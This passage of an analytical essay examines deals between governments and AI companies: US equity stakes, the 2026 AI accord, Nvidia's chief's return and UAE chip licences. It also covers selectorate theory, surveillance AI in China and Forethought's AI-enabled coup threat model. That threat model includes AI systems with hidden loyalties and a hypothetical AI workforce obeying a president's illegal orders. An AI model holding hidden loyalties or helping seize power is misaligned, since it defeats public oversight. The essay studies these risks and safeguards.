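Intel accounts for a third of the money in a larger programme of government investment. By July 2026, the administration had put roughly $26.7 billion into 30 deals that gave it shares or something similar, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The deals included a $400 million investment in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, a "golden share" that gave the government special powers over U.S. Steel, and preliminary agreements with nine quantum computing companies that the Commerce Department announced in one week. By December, the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

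No public document lists all of these holdings. The fullest account comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. At least four government agencies hold them, but only one has clear legal authority to own shares: the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress created in 2018 to invest in developing countries. Publicly traded companies must report large deals to their investors, but private companies don't have to, so outsiders may know little about private companies' deals beyond what officials chose to announce.

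The US government also bought shares during the 2008 financial crisis, but under much closer supervision. Congress created the $700 billion rescue fund and gave it a special inspector general, regular audits and an oversight panel. Even then, the inspector general complained that taxpayers did not know what the banks were doing with the rescue money.

Trump's own finances are a further concern. Ethics filings show that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment raised the share price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House points out that a trust run by his children manages his assets. But a president who owns shares in a company can profit from helping it, even if someone else manages his investments.

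### The case for public stakes

The administration argues that the country needs its own chips, minerals and magnets, and that taxpayers who pay for them should share in the profits. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called the Intel deal a "down payment" on a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like those of Norway and the UAE. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds some merit in the administration's case. US companies compete with Chinese ones that receive heavy state support, and private investors may be unwilling to fund a mine or chip factory that a subsidised competitor can undercut. If the project succeeds, a stake gives the public some of the profit that would all go to the company's owners under a grant.

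People on the left have also argued for years that companies should give the government a stake in return for public money. In 2022, Senator Bernie Sanders tried to require this of chip companies that received grants, and he later supported Trump's deal with Intel. His support counts against treating every public stake as patronage, since he has no reason to want favours for Trump's friends.

Critics accept some of this but worry about who chooses the companies and on what grounds. CSIS warns of cronyism, political interference in business decisions, and a conflict between the government's roles as investor and regulator. If the Commerce Department owns a tenth of Intel and also decides where Intel's competitors may sell their chips, it can raise the value of its shares by treating those competitors badly. A fund with published rules and independent managers would reduce the problem. Clear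 targets, like Park Chung-hee's export targets in South Korea, could also help.

### Stakes in the AI labs

In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Bernie Sanders had made a similar case a few days earlier. Trump said he had already discussed a partnership with AI executives, but the Washington Examiner reported that this claim surprised some leading firms (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

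In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. For a company worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion.

Altman's idea is closer than the Intel deal to a general law, because several companies would give up the same share. It could spread the gains from AI more widely, and a president could not offer one company a lower rate. But a government that owned 5 per cent of every leading AI company would lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers. It would therefore have a financial reason to protect the established firms, much like the ruler in Kondor and Ujhelyi's model. The incentive would be weak with only a 5 per cent stake, but it would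 matter more if the president could spend the income without asking Congress.

How much power came with the shares would also depend on the details. Non-voting shares in a fund that paid every citizen a dividend would give a president very little power. A president who controlled voting shares, as well as approvals for data centres and military contracts, would have another way to influence who runs the companies.

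Nvidia may be the next company in which the US government takes a stake. Trump said in the first week of December 2026 that he had thought about it, and White House officials told the news site Semafor that the idea was serious, though he had not yet raised it with Nvidia. Export licences give him leverage over Nvidia, as government grants did over Intel.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety at the White House with six company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies' main commitments, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), are to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a committee of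 directors to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court.

Regulation was the source of leverage in this deal. Polls showed wide distrust of AI companies, and local opposition to data centres was growing. On the same day, Trump promised the companies that he would never stifle AI's growth. He gained a promise of help for communities near data centres and something to show worried voters before the November elections. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, argues that the two sides' fortunes are now so closely tied that neither could disown a failure.

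A more innocent explanation is that governments often start with voluntary standards when a technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The accord left room to turn the commitments into law later, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described them as a statement of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Some companies were already taking these steps, though, so they may have given up little in return for the promise of light regulation.

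Hellman and his colleagues would probably have called this influence rather than state capture, because the companies helped shape the rules without any known private payment. No firm got special terms, and Anthropic signed despite its dispute with the Pentagon. But six executives had a chance that smaller competitors did not to make their case to the president over lunch, with Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Bills in Congress would replace this kind of understanding with binding rules, but none had become law by early December.

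### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China in return for export licences. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, whose sale to China the government had restricted that April. President Trump said he had first asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20%.

On 17 November, the acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China. The company also created a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. On 23 November, the board brought Huang back, and Trump claimed credit. The directors said his return posed no risk to national security, citing information from the US government.

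If Trump did get Huang his job back, it was a very large personal favour that no law authorises a president to grant. Primack argues that the president now has leverage over Huang and has shown that he can bully Nvidia's directors. Trump may also have gained directly. CBS News reported that he owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares while he was pushing for Huang's return, and that the news made the share price rise sharply.

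But Nvidia's directors had their own reasons to bring Huang back. He co-founded the company in 1993 and had led it ever since, and its shares had fallen in that autumn's sell-off. The directors might have reinstated him without any pressure, and Trump likes to take credit for good news. Records of what the White House told the board would largely settle whether pressure led to his return, and members of Congress have asked both sides for documents and testimony.

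Kress's decision on China is equally hard to interpret. Huang and Trump had negotiated the H200 deal themselves, and Nvidia abandoned it within days of Huang's departure, as one might expect if the deal depended on their personal relationship. But the government had announced stricter export rules the day before, and Nvidia was selling so few H200s in China that it lost very little by dropping the deal.

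The episode also shows how much an executive's position depends on the company's voting rules. Huang owns less than 4 per cent of Nvidia, and its directors can remove him. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the board could not force him out and he would not need a president to get him reinstated. Founders with that much control need less help from a president inside the company, though they still need licences and electricity.

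A week after his return, Huang testified to Congress in private. The White House counsel's office had sent his lawyers guidance urging him to consider how disclosure might affect national security. His lawyer said it did not tell him to withhold anything. Such guidance is not unusual when a witness has talked with a president about foreign policy. But Huang, who might have owed his job to the person the lawmakers were asking about, repeatedly told the committees that he could not recall his communications with the administration.

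### The United Arab Emirates

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. He chairs a sovereign wealth fund and G42, the country's leading AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

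Tahnoon wanted advanced American chips, which the US government could allow or refuse. World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's three sons co-founded in 2024, was seeking investors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Days before Trump's inauguration, investors tied to Tahnoon agree to buy 49% of World Liberty for a reported $500 million |
| March 2025 | Tahnoon meets Trump at the White House, and the UAE promises to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. MGX announces a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance |
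| May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in its digital currency, USD1. The administration drops the Biden government's chip export rules, and Trump announces an AI agreement in Abu Dhabi |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300s |
| Early 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49% stake |

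The share purchase paid the Trump family directly. The Journal reported that the buyers would pay half the price up front and that $187 million of this would go to Trump family entities. The price valued the months-old company at about $1 billion. Its best-known asset was its connection to an incoming president, although investors sometimes pay that much for a new business.

In the Binance transaction, by contrast, MGX paid with USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that holders can exchange for a dollar. To get $2 billion in tokens, MGX had to hand over $2 billion, which went into a reserve of cash and government debt. The business behind the token keeps the interest on that reserve until the holder exchanges the tokens for dollars. At 4 per cent, $2 billion earns about $80 million a year before costs. MGX could have paid Binance in dollars or in a better-established stablecoin, so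 its choice of USD1 was valuable to World Liberty.

The chips have arrived more slowly than press reports of the May agreement suggested. Those reports described up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. The November authorisation allowed G42 to buy at most about a third of its reported share for a single year.

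All the Americans involved deny an exchange. Trump told reporters that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House counsel, David Warrington, denied that Trump had any part in business deals that would affect his official duties. A World Liberty spokesperson, David Wachsman, called any link between the sale and the chip decision "100% false". Senator Elizabeth Warren called the affair "corruption, plain and simple" and asked officials to testify.

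The order of events fits Warren's accusation, but it also fits an ordinary change of policy. Trump wanted to scrap the Biden rules for many countries, and his officials argued that Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese technology. Saudi Arabia is the best available comparison. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, has no known stake in World Liberty, but it received the same authorisation as G42 on the same day. This is some evidence that the UAE would have got its chips anyway, though the comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia has its own business ties to the president's family.

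There may have been no explicit bargain. An official who knows that a foreign government has just paid the president's family has a reason to treat that government generously, even if nobody has mentioned chips. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, shows how such knowledge can spread. His sons also helped to found World Liberty, and a person close to him said that he had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but had not taken part in them. The public facts are enough to establish a conflict of interest, but to prove an exchange, investigators would need messages or testimony linking the payment to the licence.

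### Which deals look like patronage

Five questions help separate patronage from industrial policy: Could an official grant or refuse the deal at will? Did only one firm benefit? Could the public see the terms? Did the ruler profit personally? Could anyone challenge the deal in court?

| Deal | Discretionary? | Exclusive to one firm? | Hidden? | Privately profitable to the ruler? | Open to challenge in court? |
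|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% share of H20 and MI308 sales | Yes | No, two firms | Bargaining private, rate public | No known payment | In theory, but the firms prefer to pay |
| 25% on H200 sales | Yes | Mostly Nvidia | Licence numbers secret until November 2026 | Possibly, through Nvidia shares | In theory, as above |
| Intel stake | Yes | Yes | Terms public, pressure hidden | Possibly, through later share purchases | Yes, and a shareholder has sued |
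| Other federal stakes | Yes | Each deal covers one firm | Partly | Unknown | Yes, if a plaintiff can show harm |
| Proposed 5% of AI labs | Depends on the law | No | Only a proposal | Depends who controls the income | Depends on the law |
| September 2026 accord | Yes | No, six firms | Text public, talks private | No known payment | Hardly, since it binds nobody |
| Huang's return | Yes, if pressure decided it | Yes | Mostly | Possibly, through Nvidia shares | Only with difficulty |
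| UAE chips and World Liberty | Yes | No, Humain got the same | Stake hidden for a year | Yes, through the family firm | Only with difficulty |

The UAE case comes closest to patronage because it combines a secret payment to the president's family with a decision left to his officials' discretion. It would not be a patronage deal, as defined here, if the chips were unrelated to the payment. Huang's return is the next most worrying case. The favour was personal and the president held shares, but it is unclear whether he changed the outcome.

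The government's stake in Intel is harder to classify. Keeping advanced chipmaking in the country is an ordinary goal of industrial policy, and the shares belong to the public, so a later president of either party will inherit any that remain. But the government got them by threatening to turn against a company it was supposed to be helping, a method similar to that of Guriev and Sonin's strong ruler. The stakes in miners and magnet makers look much more like industrial policy, as long as officials can explain why they chose one company over another.

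The chip licences resemble a tax whose rate the president negotiates with the firms. They are less like patronage than this suggests, because the money was to go to the Treasury and two competing firms got the same terms in August 2025. The main danger is the precedent, since a president who can sell permission to one industry can charge allies less than opponents.

None of these deals has yet shut a leading American AI company out of the market. The H200 licences would have strengthened Nvidia's Chinese customers, many of which compete with American AI companies, and the Intel stake supports a potential alternative to TSMC. But more companies now need the president's goodwill, and he could use that power to exclude a rival company later without a new law.

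## How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

Even a ruler whom every AI company wants to please needs people to carry out orders. Ben Ali's relatives dominated Tunisia's most protected sectors, but their companies could not stop the protests that forced him from power. Park Chung-hee's control of credit in South Korea did not prevent his own intelligence chief from killing him.

Patronage lets a ruler buy people's cooperation, but it has never removed the need for it. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a ruler might need a deal with only one supplier instead of bargains with thousands of people.

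### Why a small coalition is cheap

Selectorate theory explains which people a ruler must please and how. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. A shorter version, *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), distinguishes the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler must keep satisfied, from the selectorate, everyone with some chance of joining that coalition. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, and so a large selectorate, but he needed to satisfy only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

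Rulers can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts or protection from prosecution, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as education and the rule of law. A ruler with 100 units to spend on favours can give 10 to each of ten supporters, but only 0.1 to each of 1,000. The ruler with ten supporters can simply bribe them, while the ruler with 1,000 may please them more by spending the money on schools and honest courts.

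In practice, a ruler can usually keep most of the 100, because defecting is risky. A challenger may promise a supporter a fortune and then choose other allies after taking office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, work out how much a ruler must pay to make staying as attractive as defecting. If we leave out public goods and count every unit of favours as equally valuable, their condition becomes:

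Yearly payment needed = challenger's offer × (1 − d)/(1 − d × p)

As before, d is the weight that people give to next year compared with this year, and p is the chance that a defector would keep a place in the challenger's coalition after the first year. The following figures are for a d of 0.9, a selectorate of 2,000 members, and a challenger who would offer the whole budget in the first year. The last column adds a supporter whom every challenger would need, such as the only supplier of the AI that runs the police.

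| | 1,000 supporters | 10 replaceable supporters | 9 replaceable supporters and 1 irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's offer to each | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of keeping a place (p) | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% for nine, 100% for one |
| Yearly payment to each | 0.018 | 1.0 | 1.0 for nine, 10 for one |
| Total yearly cost to the ruler | 18 | 10 | 19 |

Cutting the coalition from 1,000 supporters to ten saves the ruler 8 units a year, even though each remaining supporter gets about 55 times as much. But the AI supplier risks nothing by switching sides, since the challenger would need the same AI. The supplier can therefore demand as much as the challenger would offer, and that payment cancels the saving.

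Rulers therefore have a strong reason to keep their supporters replaceable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that almost any Soviet citizen had a small chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could always find a substitute for a disloyal official. A president who replaced 990 officials with software from Tern would need a substitute for Tern as well. However, the calculation leaves out threats, and a president who could arrest Tern's founder might pay less for the software.

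Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's paper is also relevant to how AI could affect a government's income. Freedom of assembly and a free press help people organise against a ruler, but in the paper's model they also make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore loses much more money by suppressing these freedoms than a ruler with income from oil or foreign aid. In the paper's data, governments with oil or aid income tended to become more authoritarian when they faced a threat of revolution, while governments without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise.

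If AI did most of the work in an economy, it could affect a ruler the way oil revenue does. The ruler could tax a few data centres instead of millions of workers, and a general strike would do much less damage. No country has such an economy, so this is an extrapolation from the effects of oil revenue and foreign aid.

The theory's basic logic, that a ruler can give more to each of ten people than to each of a thousand, is stronger than the statistical evidence for the theory. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the tests in the 2003 book have omitted variable bias, meaning that effects attributed to coalition size may come from something left out of the analysis. Coalition size is also hard to measure, as the theory's founders acknowledge.

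### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI companies and an autocracy can strengthen each other comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest led local governments to buy the technology, whether the technology reduced later unrest, and whether the contracts made the companies more innovative.

The study combined three kinds of records. A database of news reports listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among almost 3 million government contracts, the study identified 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial-recognition AI. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. Software registrations showed how many new products each of 7,837 companies had released.

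The researchers compared security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI within each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) across quarters, adjusting for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

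Some other local change could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather, but have little to do with police plans to buy software. The estimated effect was larger in this test, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

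It was harder to find out whether the AI worked, because police bought it where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied the effect of weather that favoured unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more police AI. One extra standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Adding high-resolution cameras as well reduced it by about half, though cameras alone did not reduce it.

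AI contracts with public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose because places with more AI were better governed. But the standard error for the estimate of a quarter implies a 95 per cent range from almost nothing to about a half. Censorship might also distort the news data, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive the authorities find them.

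Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on. The replacement was only partial, since the police still needed people to analyze the output and make arrests.

The companies benefited too. After winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some were for shops and other commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect, so police work seems to have offered more than good relations with local officials. It likely also gave companies access to police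 data, which they could use to improve their products for all customers.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression. The contracting they studied also differs from a patronage deal, because the Chinese state got the AI it wanted without relying on any one owner. At least 1,095 companies won security contracts, and the study did not measure whether their owners had ties to officials. The state similarly kept Ant Group running after reducing Jack Ma's control.

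Rulers elsewhere can buy similar systems. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and these purchases coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. The paper found no such pattern in mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies.

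Much of this data came from the companies' own announcements. American companies may be less willing to publicise sales to autocracies, but the comparisons between China and other exporters gave similar results when the United States was excluded. The timing does not prove that the imported AI caused the political decline, because a ruler who is dismantling checks on power may buy cameras as one of many steps.

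Whether this partnership lasts may depend on how well the surveillance works. In a theoretical model, Gomes (2026) found that a deeply autocratic government could coexist with fast AI progress if its surveillance was effective. If the surveillance was ineffective, AI technology, output and welfare declined as autocracy deepened.

### Why surveillance is not enough

Cameras can identify protesters, but someone still has to arrest them. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that prediction has limits too. Suppose a city of a million people has ten whom the government would consider a genuine threat, and an AI system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably flag all or nearly all of the ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people. If the police investigate everyone flagged, they waste time and create new enemies, but if they raise the threshold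 for an alert, they miss more of the genuine threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI cannot remove this trade-off. They are right in principle, but the trade-off may matter much less in practice. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag only about 100 innocent people, and a more capable AI could check each case without adding to the police's work. The other problems they raise are harder to solve with better technology. People who know that a system is watching them change their language and habits, and local officials alter the numbers to please their superiors.

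Iran's leaders still depended on men who were willing to shoot, even after the government installed AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Many women continued to defy the code. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

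*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that rulers will continue to depend on other people because those who enforce their orders can shirk, defect or disobey. This describes surveillance today well, but it would no longer hold if machines could do both the watching and the enforcing.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, weapons research, persuasion and hacking. It also assumes that AI can control robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They argue that such AI could let a small group or even one person seize power, including in an established democracy, and they identify three risk factors.

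First, AI systems could be loyal to one leader. Soldiers and officials have consciences, families and careers to consider, so a ruler has to earn and keep their loyalty. A ruler who controlled how an AI workforce behaved would not need to earn its loyalty. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders.

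Second, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while favouring whoever controlled their development. Inspectors could find these loyalties very hard to detect, particularly if the developer's technology were far ahead of their own. A government could buy a system it thought was neutral and discover its real loyalty too late.

Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought suggests that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matched human experts, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Someone with sole use of these copies would have more strategists, lawyers and engineers than any government, and none of them would leak information to the press.

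These risks can reinforce each other. For example, better strategic advice could help a head of state work out where loyal systems would be most useful. All three risks require AI far more capable than any available when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it.

The argument does not require AI to replace everyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. A ruler might need loyal machines only in the capital, for a few days, and could replace other people afterwards.

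### What the ruler and the owner each bring

A ruler has legal authority and an owner has the technology, so together they could create each of Forethought's three risk factors more easily than either could alone.

| Risk factor | What the ruler adds | What the owner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Orders to use the AI in ministries and the armed forces | Systems that give priority to the leader's instructions |
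| Hidden loyalties | Protection from outside inspection | Control over how the company develops its systems |
| Exclusive access | Secrecy rules, chips and electricity, and obstacles for rivals | The most capable model, before anyone else can use it |

Suppose Tern's tracking software works well, and the interior ministry asks for more. Over three years, Tern's AI starts to plan police patrols, read officials' messages for signs of disloyalty and fly the army's drones. The president then decrees that all government AI must treat instructions from his office as final. Tern's founder agrees to make the change in return for a permanent monopoly.

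Each step has an ordinary justification. Patrols become more efficient, the messages might reveal corruption, and a president is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces. But if the president later ignores a court ruling or cancels an election, he needs far fewer people to cooperate. His winning coalition may have shrunk to the founder, a defence minister and a few technicians.

The founder has become much more important to the president, but that may not last. Forethought warns that a coup leader could use AI to replace even close allies. If Tern's systems could maintain and improve themselves under the president's instructions, the president would no longer need the founder who helped build them. If the founder kept final control over the systems, the president would be at risk instead. The public would have little say in either case.

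### When a deal would be enough

A deal of this kind would probably need five conditions to give a ruler and an owner lasting control: AI can do the state's essential work, one supplier is well ahead of the others, few people inside the company have to agree, the ruler can give that company inputs that its rivals cannot get, and outsiders cannot see the terms. Strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For instance, a supplier with a very large lead would need less help from the ruler.

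The jobs that matter most are those whose holders could stop a ruler by refusing to do them. By late 2026, AI agents could do a large amount of office work and programming, and evidence from China shows AI replacing some police patrols. But governments still need people to guard buildings, make arrests and fight. As the killings in Iran showed, a ruler facing a mass uprising still depends on armed men. Replacing the people a ruler depends on is the condition furthest from being met, although a government could become unable to work without AI well before it could work without people.

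No supplier is clearly ahead either. Judging by Akimitsu's figures, customers spread their use across many models, and several American companies offer systems of similar quality. This could change quickly if AI took over most of the work of improving AI, because the leading company could use its better systems to pull further ahead. Outsiders might not notice at first, since companies test and use their models internally before selling them.

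The number of people who must agree to a deal varies widely between companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, xAI's owner. A ruler could reach an agreement with either company by persuading one man. Anthropic splits control between its co-founders and a trust, whose members hold no Anthropic stock and elect most of its directors. More people could block a secret deal there, but only if they heard about it.

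An owner with most of a company's votes can dismiss or overrule the board, but still needs engineers to carry out a deal. If each person involved had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it, a plan involving 100 people would have only a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, while one involving ten would have an 82 per cent chance. AI that does the work of 90 engineers removes 90 possible whistleblowers, so, like voting control, it reduces the number of people who could block or expose the deal.

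Rulers can already favour one company over another, but their power to do so is limited. In the United States, state governments, utilities and private investors control many of the things AI companies need, and no deal since 2025 has given a leading AI developer exclusive access to chips or electricity. A government that owned the power company and approved every data centre would have more control, but most countries with such governments do not have the world's best AI companies.

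Secrecy is common in these deals but hard to keep, as the UAE case showed. Even if a contract is published, legislators might not find the most important term in it, which is whose instructions the AI follows when instructions conflict. That could depend on how the company trained the system.

In late 2026, the ruler's favours and the secrecy needed for a deal are partly in place, and at some companies one person can agree to it. Such a deal would not end a ruler's dependence on everyone else, because the technology is not yet capable enough and the leading suppliers are too evenly matched.

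### What could still get in the way

Competition between companies with equally good AI is the most obvious protection, because it lets opposition parties, courts and regional governments use systems the ruler does not control. Armed forces could also buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, so that no single company's AI controls enough weapons for a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly calls for many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, both within and between countries.

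But rivals help only if their systems are in the right places. An equally capable model in a bank's data centre will not stop a drone that runs on Tern's software. Rivals may also have their own deals with the ruler, and prefer keeping their contracts to helping the opposition. Forethought considers the danger much greater with a single leading project, but still serious with several.

Open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, make it harder for one group to keep capable AI to itself. The best are some months behind the leading closed models. At today's pace, an opposition newspaper or a small country can still have very good AI despite that delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If progress became ten times faster and the delay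 stayed the same, a model six months behind would lag by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace.

A president who could run the police on a free, open model would not need Tern's founder and could pay him much less. That makes a patronage deal less likely, but it does not protect the public from a president who has enough chips and a few skilled technicians.

Employees can also refuse. Engineers at the leading companies can easily find other jobs, and their employer may share their objections, as Anthropic did when it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Their ability to refuse may be the best protection available now, because building advanced AI still takes many talented people. It will weaken if AI does more of that work. Forethought describes a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Management overrules the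 engineers who ask for stricter ethical limits because it thinks the limits would reduce productivity.

An AI system that refused to help cancel an election could restore some of the resistance that soldiers and officials now provide. Developers train models to follow the law and to avoid undermining human oversight. Forethought wants developers to write such rules down and have independent groups test whether their systems follow them.

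The difficulty with a rule against helping coups is that the model's owner chooses its training. A model that accepts correction from its developer will accept it from whoever controls the developer, and a company might give the government a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Training a model to obey the law offers less protection if the ruler can change the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that AI agents could help would-be autocrats use legal procedures to do this, and could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state. The rule is therefore most useful when people outside both the company and the ruler's office can check it.

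The ruler and the owner may also quarrel, because both want the final say over the system's instructions and, as in Guriev and Sonin's model, nobody else can enforce their bargain. A dispute could end the deal before it did much damage, especially if one side revealed the terms.

Quarrels between a ruler and a technology owner might not keep power from becoming concentrated. If the two needed each other as much as Trump and Musk did in 2025, they might settle on joint control, with each able to block the other. And if one of them won outright after AI had taken over most of the state's work, power would be in even fewer hands than they had planned. Quarrels are a better safeguard early on, while generals, judges and other companies are still strong enough to take advantage of them.

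### How 272 experts rated the risk

Many specialists take the concentration of power seriously, although few surveys have compared it directly with other risks from AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

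Experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5, fourth among the 24 risks and just behind the top three, which all scored 3.49. On average, they estimated an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 25 per cent) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and an 11 per cent chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5 per cent of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

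The 18 per cent figure covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", also included AI making the rich richer. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as irreversible authoritarian rule. A large economic loss could therefore count even if every government stayed in place.

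Such numbers depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. Also, only experts who said they knew about a risk rated it, and people may specialise in a risk because they already find it worrying. The question about greatest concerns avoids this problem because everyone could choose from the whole list, and power centralisation still came second.

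## Courts, prosecutors and public inquiries as checks

Rival AI companies and reluctant engineers can make a patronage deal less useful to a ruler. Judges and prosecutors can do more, because they can cancel a licence, recover money and send people to prison. But someone has to bring them a case first, and most patronage deals never lead to one.

### How a legal check works

Courts can act only after a deal becomes known. Tern's president and its founder both want to keep theirs secret, and each favour, such as a dropped tax audit, looks ordinary by itself. It usually takes a leaked document, an angry insider or a persistent journalist to connect the favours, and Tern's founder controls one of the newspapers.

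Someone then needs standing, the legal right to bring a case. A company that lost business to Tern might have it, but an ordinary citizen usually would not. The firm that gets a favour may have standing but not want to sue. Nvidia, for example, has not sued over its payments on chip sales, despite the argument that they amount to an export tax. Prosecutors don't need to have been harmed, but in many countries the ruler can appoint and dismiss them.

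Investigators also need evidence. A licence followed by friendly news coverage looks suspicious but does not prove an exchange, so they have to be able to demand messages and bank records and to question people under oath. But Tern's founder might delete the messages, and the president might declare them state secrets.

A judge then has to decide against the ruler. The ruler may have chosen the judge, or the law may give officials so much discretion that even a corrupt decision is hard to call illegal.

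Finally, a court ruling works as a check only if the ruler complies. The president could ignore the ruling or pardon the founder. He could also obey in form only. If a court cancelled Tern's licence because nobody else had been allowed to bid, he could hold an auction with conditions that only Tern could meet.

Punishments are easier to challenge in court than favours, because a company that loses its licence for annoying the president knows what has happened and has a strong reason to sue.

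### Park Geun-hye and Samsung

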